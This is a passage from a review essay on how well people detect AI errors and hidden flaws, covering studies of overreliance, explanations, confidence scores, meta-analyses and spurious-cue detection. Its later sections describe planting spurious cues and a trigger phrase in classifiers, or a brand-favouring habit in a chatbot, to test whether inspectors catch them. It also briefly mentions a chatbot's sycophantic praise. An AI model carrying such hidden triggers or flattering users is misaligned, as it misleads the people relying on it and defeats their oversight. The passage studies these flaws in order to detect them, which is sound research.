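The title says that the lesson "does not reduce" overreliance, which is the mistake described above. The 95% interval for the change in acceptance of wrong solutions, calculated from the published averages, runs from a fall of about 27 percentage points to a rise of 13, so a large benefit is still possible. Puppart and Aru also doubt that the text simply made students distrust ChatGPT, because distrust should have made them reject wrong solutions too. But acceptance of correct solutions fell by about 18 points, and a fall of the same size for wrong ones is well within the interval, so general distrust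 fits the data quite well.

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from a longer lesson. In a French school, 76 pupils aged about 13 to 15 attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail, where they also practised checking prompts and answers. Two days later, they and 40 other pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half the prompts left out important information.

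| | Workshop (76) | No workshop (40) |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete prompts accepted | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Complete prompts accepted | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score out of 20 | 11.38 | 10.29 |

The result for follow-up questions is the most impressive. The evidence that pupils got better at spotting bad prompts is weaker, because the workshop's effect on incomplete prompts did not differ significantly from its effect on complete ones (p = .228). Final scores improved slightly (p = .040). Pupils' self-rated attitudes to AI and knowledge of it did not correlate with those scores (r = .01), which is another reason for studies to observe how people use a chatbot as well as asking them about it.

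In this study, unlike the Estonian one, the school's timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, so the groups may have differed in science ability or in their teachers. Clerc and colleagues acknowledge the possible difference in science ability but didn't measure it. Their analysis also treats pupils as if the researchers had assigned them individually, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are. In addition, 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test, whereas the other group had only one session to attend.

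The two studies don't really contradict each other. The Estonian students spent about four minutes reading, while the French pupils spent two hours in a workshop that included practice with a chatbot. One study counted how often participants accepted wrong answers, and the other mostly counted how often they rewrote prompts and asked questions. Both lessons also combined an explanation of the mechanism with practical advice, so what pupils learned about how a model works may not have contributed even to the workshop's success. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same practice and only one of them the explanation.

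## Testing whether people catch a model's errors and hidden flaws

A person who understands a model should be better at deciding when to rely on it. To test this, researchers give participants a model that is sometimes wrong and record which outputs they accept. They can also plant a flaw in a model and see whether participants judge it unfit to use.

### Counting right and wrong outputs separately

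*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) defines overreliance as the percentage of a model's wrong outputs that people accept. The opposite mistake, underreliance, is rejecting correct outputs. Researchers have to count both, because anything that makes people more suspicious of all outputs will reduce overreliance. The Estonian students who read the longer text about ChatGPT may simply have become more suspicious.

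The number of possible answers affects how many of a model's wrong outputs people agree with by chance. Someone who ignores the model and guesses will still agree with half of them if each question has two answers, and a quarter if each has four.

Participants can also agree with a model by coincidence. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, therefore had participants answer before seeing the model's output, then counted how often they switched to the model's answer when the two differed. Switching is a better measure of reliance than agreement, though answering first may make people think harder than they would outside the study.

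The other basic measure is accuracy. Researchers compare people who have the model's help with people working alone and with the model alone. The combination is worth having if assisted people beat both. If they beat only unassisted people, using the model's answers alone would be more accurate.

An explanation can improve accuracy without helping anyone spot an error. Suppose that a model answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a person working alone gets 60% right, whether or not the model does. Shown the model's answers, the person copies them a quarter of the time and otherwise decides alone. An explanation sounds convincing, so with it the person copies half the time:

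| Invented example | Model's answer only | Answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 56 of 80 (70%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 11 of 20 (55%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Correct decisions | 65 of 100 | 70 of 100 |

The explanation raises accuracy by five points, although overreliance has gone up by 15 points and the person has become worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones. In general, if $h$ is the person's accuracy alone, $m$ is the model's, and $c$ is the share of cases in which the person copies, then

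$$\text{accuracy} = (1-c)\,h + c\,m$$

Copying the model more often raises people's accuracy whenever the model is more accurate than they are. If the model were right only half the time, the same explanation would lower their accuracy from 57.5% to 55%.

In an experiment by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People working alone were right 51.1% of the time, people with the model's help 74.6%, and the model alone 87.0%. The explanations in that experiment seem to have made people more willing to accept the model's answer whether it was right or wrong, as Zhang and colleagues noted.

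Bansal, Wu and colleagues (*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, 2020) looked at eight earlier studies of this kind, including Lai and Tan's. In all eight, the model alone did better than people using it. In the fat-content experiment described earlier, for example, the model scored 75% and people using it scored 74%. Such studies can show that explanations bring people closer to the model's accuracy, but they are a poor test of whether explanations help people catch its mistakes.

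### Confidence scores against explanations

Two experiments from 2020 tried to fix this by using models about as accurate as the participants. They also tested whether an explanation is more useful than simply showing the model's confidence in its answer.

Zhang and colleagues asked 72 crowdworkers to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight facts such as age and occupation. After 20 practice cases, each participant judged 40 more, chosen so that the model's confidence was very high for some and close to chance for others. Half the participants saw this confidence, stated as the number of times out of ten that the model was right about similar people.

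Participants who saw the model's confidence scores switched to its answer more often when its confidence was above 80%, while those who didn't see the scores switched about equally often at every confidence level. But seeing the scores didn't make people's final decisions more accurate. People working alone were right 65% of the time, compared with 75% for the model, and they were less accurate than the model at every confidence level. Even when the model's confidence was low and people had good reason to doubt its answer, their own answers were no better. Showing people when a model is likely to be wrong improves their decisions only if they have, or can look up, information the model lacks.

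A second experiment replaced the confidence scores with bars showing how much each fact had pushed the prediction up or down. The bars didn't help people distinguish reliable predictions from unreliable ones or improve accuracy. But only nine people saw the bars, and Zhang and colleagues compared them with two other groups of nine. By the formula given earlier, comparing groups of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 1.3 standard deviations or larger, so the result is weak evidence that explanations don't work.

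The study by Bansal and colleagues was much larger, with 1,626 participants, about 100 in each condition. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose examples so that the model was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law school questions, close to people's accuracy in pilot tests. Participants could earn a bonus, but always following the model on the reviews was not enough to get it.

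The comparison group saw the model's answer and its confidence, and in all three tasks they were more accurate than either the model or people working alone. On beer reviews, people alone scored 82%, the model 84%, and people with the model's answer and confidence 89%. With the words that had most influenced the model also highlighted, accuracy was 88%, which was not a significant difference (p = .24). Explanations made no significant difference in the other two tasks either.

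That average combines two opposite effects. For beer reviews and law school questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. This resembles the apartment-price experiments, where people who could see the model's workings were worse at correcting its most obvious mistake. For book reviews, however, the explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the model was wrong. After seeing the results, Bansal and colleagues suggested that the model's errors on book reviews were easy to spot, so people learned to be careful.

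The law school result is also weak evidence about interpretability interfaces. The researchers had no automatic method that produced reasonable explanations for these questions, so they condensed explanations from a test-preparation book and wrote their own arguments for the wrong options. When the model was wrong, people therefore saw a competent argument for its answer that had nothing to do with how the model had reached it, and unsurprisingly this misled them. The experiment tested how persuasive such arguments are. A chatbot that fluently defends a wrong answer may well have the same effect, but a faithful display of the model's internals might not.

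Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting the evidence for both answers whenever the model was unsure. As intended, people agreed with the model less often in those cases, but they didn't become significantly more accurate. As in the income experiment, doubting the model wasn't enough for people to find the right answer.

### Explanations that make errors easy to check

Explanations have helped people reject wrong outputs when reading the explanation was a quick way to check the answer. In *A Study of Explainability Features to Scrutinize Faceted Filtering Results*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2021) showed 200 crowdworkers film plot summaries that a model had assigned to two or three genres. Participants had to say whether all the genres were correct. In half the cases, at least one was wrong.

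Each person used four versions of the interface in varying order, with ten films for each. One version showed only the model's genres. Another added its confidence in each genre, a third let people highlight the sentences that had most influenced it, and the last had both features. The rates for wrong outputs below follow from the averages that Qu and colleagues published:

| Interface | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Accuracy |
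|---|---|---|---|
| Genres only | 81% | about 66% | 57.7% |
| With confidence | 82% | about 67% | 57.7% |
| With highlighting | 80% | about 59% | 60.4% |
| With both | 83% | about 59% | 62.2% |

With both highlighting and confidence scores, people accepted fewer wrong outputs and just as many right ones, so they had become better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. Their accuracy was significantly higher than with the genres alone. The improvement with highlighting alone was not significant, but most of the benefit probably came from the highlighting, since confidence scores alone had no effect. People also found the task easier with the highlighting and took no longer to do it.

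The improvement was 4.5 percentage points, and people still accepted well over half of the wrong outputs. Qu and colleagues also say that participants outperformed the system, but accepting every output would have scored only 50%, because the researchers had chosen films so that half the model's outputs were wrong. A model used in practice would usually be right more often, so people's unnecessary rejections would lower their accuracy more.

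The highlighting may have worked because people could judge the highlighted sentences for themselves. If the model labels a film a romance and the brightest sentence describes a car chase, the reader can see that the evidence is poor. Qu and colleagues also used an unusually simple model. It classified summaries by which words they contained, and the researchers scored each sentence by running the same model on it.

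Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking a model against the benefit of being right, and that explanations fail when checking them takes as much work as doing the task. They tested this in five experiments, with 731 people in total, using mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested the correct exit 80% of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted a path from the start to the exit it suggested, and when the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

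In the first experiment, with 340 people, the highlighted path made no detectable difference to overreliance in small or medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in the largest ones, which were 50 by 50 squares. Solving a maze that size is slow, but following the highlighted path to check whether it crosses a wall is fairly quick.

The next experiment gave the same path as a long list of directions, such as "left, up, right". People who saw this list accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the highlighting, and about as many as people who got no explanation. The list and the highlighting contained the same information, so the difference came from how hard they were to use. In a small exploratory test, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong suggestion. Raising the bonus for each correct answer from one cent to 50 cents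 also reduced overreliance, which supports the claim that people decide how much checking is worth the effort.

These are the best results for explanations in this area, but a maze is an ideal case. A path through a wall proves that the suggestion is wrong, and anyone can see it. No model was involved, so the path isn't evidence about a model's internals. Most interpretability interfaces don't give users such visible proof of an error. A long "sycophantic" wedge on the sunburst chart might be a reason to doubt a chatbot's praise for a business plan, but it doesn't help the user judge whether the plan is good. A tool that highlighted the contract passage behind a chatbot's summary would be closer to the maze, because the user could check the summary against the passage.

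### What the pooled studies show

Individual experiments differ so much that a few chosen examples can support almost any conclusion. The meta-analysis *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines results from 27 articles in which people made decisions with a right answer. People given a model's predictions with explanations did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations (95% interval 0.28 to 0.76), but better than people given the predictions alone by only 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16).

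Almost all the benefit therefore came from the predictions. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points, an effect of 0.09 is less than one point, and a study would need about 2,000 people per group to detect it reliably. The true effect may be even smaller, since it was 0.05 and not statistically significant in the studies that Haag rated as having a low risk of bias, compared with 0.28 in those with a high risk. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

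This is good evidence that adding an explanation doesn't usually improve decisions much. It doesn't show what happens when the model is wrong, because Haag analysed overall accuracy, where better decisions when the model is right can cancel out worse ones when it is wrong, as happened with the beer reviews. Haag also excluded studies where each person tried several interfaces and studies where people predicted a model's output, so the analysis doesn't show whether explanations improve understanding.

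Another analysis, *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025), suggests that feedback matters. It re-examined 74 studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had pooled in 2024. On average, people working with AI had done worse than the better of the two alone. Only ten of the studies told participants the right answer after each case in any of their conditions.

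When people had explanations but no such feedback, they did worse than the better of the two by 0.31 standard deviations (95% interval 0.11 to 0.48). When they had both, they did better by 0.30, although the interval for that estimate includes zero (−0.18 to 0.48). A plausible reason is that feedback lets people learn which kinds of explanation go with wrong answers.

Berger and colleagues' evidence doesn't fully support their conclusion that explanations help only when people can learn from feedback. None of the 74 studies randomly assigned whether people got feedback, so studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks. Feedback also isn't enough to ensure that explanations help. Participants in the income experiment and in the study by Bansal and colleagues learned the right answer after every case, but explanations still didn't improve their accuracy.

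Chatbot users rarely get prompt feedback, so a trial of a trait display could test the effect of feedback by telling half the participants after each exchange whether the chatbot's answer was correct. The trial should also count separately how often participants accept correct and incorrect answers. The trust ratings in the 2025 MIT trial can't show whether people who saw the chart would have relied on the chatbot more when its answers were correct.

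### Flaws planted in a model

A model can be right about every case someone tries and still have a serious flaw. For example, a model trained to judge bone age from X-rays of hands might rely on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image because most of the images from young children had that tag. Researchers call such a tag a spurious cue. Someone who checks only the model's answers won't notice the flaw until the model is given X-rays from somewhere else. If displays of a model's workings are useful at all, they should help people catch flaws like this.

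Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, first checked whether feature attribution maps contained the information people would need to spot a flaw. They trained a classifier on pictures in which every bird appeared against sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The classifier could then label backgrounds with no animal in them as bird or dog with 97% accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned to use the background. The maps for this model highlighted the background.

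They then had 54 people play the part of a quality tester at a company selling models that identify animals. Participants saw pictures of dogs with the model's predictions and one of three kinds of attribution map. They rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend the model for sale. Some models were sound, and others had a planted defect:

| Median rating | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
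|---|---|---|---|
| Sound model | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Model relying on a spurious cue | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Model trained on some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With two of the three maps, people rated the model with the spurious cue lower than the sound one. Most of them also reported that the map hadn't highlighted the part of the picture they expected, but they weren't sure what to make of this. Some still recommended the model, and as a group they rejected it less firmly than the other defective ones.

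They were much surer about the model trained on wrong labels, but mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. The maps would have helped little, since in the researchers' tests a mislabelled picture produced nearly the same map as a correctly labelled one. Everyone in the study saw maps, so we can't tell how people would have rated the models from the predictions alone.

A larger study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), corrected this. The researchers recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, and included a condition that showed predictions without explanations. They told only one randomly chosen group that the model might rely on a spurious cue. This comparison is valuable because people inspecting a model in practice often don't know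 what kind of flaw to look for.

The researchers confirmed that each flaw was real by adding the cue to pictures that the model had not put in a certain class and measuring how often the model then changed its answer to that class. If adding a striped pattern to 200 pictures changes 180 of the answers, the score is 0.9. They counted a model as flawed if it scored above 0.85 and as normal if it scored below 0.1. They could therefore grade participants' verdicts on a model without relying on any of the displays.

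Participants rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, with the help of one of three displays. One was an attribution map, and another showed the training pictures that had most influenced a prediction. The third, concept activation, scored how much the model depended on each concept in a list. None of the displays helped participants unless the researchers had warned them about spurious cues. Even then, only concept activation helped, and only when the cue was visible, like a tag or stripes, rather than a slight blur in the background.

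It makes sense that concept activation did best when people had been warned, because it can test only for concepts that someone has thought to list. By the time "hospital tag" is on the list, most of the work of finding the flaw is done. The sunburst chart has the same limitation, since it shows only the traits its designers chose. Participants in the MIT trials were also closer to the warned group than ordinary users are, because the researchers had told them which traits to consider.

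In tests without participants, the 2022 paper also found that attribution maps sometimes suggested that a model relied on a cue when it didn't. A study that includes only flawed models would miss this, and someone who rejected every model would get a perfect score. People using a tool who rejected 80% of flawed models and 60% of sound ones would be worse at telling them apart than people who rejected 50% and 10%.

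### Tools for specialists

With sparse autoencoders, people might not need to guess the flaw in advance, because the autoencoders produce a list of features without anyone choosing the concepts. But the list is too long for anyone to read in full. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool that sorts the features by how they relate to a classifier's predictions and mistakes. In the paper's example, the model classifies news articles as world, sports, business or science, and the autoencoder has 6,144 features. A user can find, for instance, which features tend to be active in science articles that the model wrongly labels as business.

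Five PhD students who already knew about sparse autoencoders (SAEs) tried the tool. After a tutorial and some practice questions, each spent 30 minutes exploring the news model, then gave feedback in an interview. They found the rankings helpful but wanted to see whole articles instead of snippets. Without the full text, they sometimes couldn't tell whether the model had made a mistake or the article's official label was wrong. They also found features with no clear meaning, and one student said the tool would be "limited by the quality of the SAEs".

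These comments are useful for improving the software, which was the purpose of the study. They don't show whether SAEfarer helps people understand a model, because the researchers didn't score what the students concluded and nobody explored the model without the tool. The researchers also didn't plant a flaw in the model, so the students had nothing definite to discover.

The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues suggests how to turn this into a proper test. Researchers could train some news classifiers to label any article containing a particular harmless phrase as sports, confirm the flaw by inserting the phrase into articles, and train other classifiers normally. They would then give half the participants SAEfarer and the other half an ordinary table of articles and predictions, without telling either group what to look for. Participants would say whether each model was fit to use and,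 if not, what was wrong with it. If most articles containing the phrase really were about sports, sorting features by the model's errors might miss the flaw, so the test would also show whether people think to check the features behind correct predictions.

The same design would work for a chatbot with a planted habit, such as favouring one brand. The comparison group should have a plain chat window and as much time as the others, because people can learn a lot about a chatbot by questioning it.
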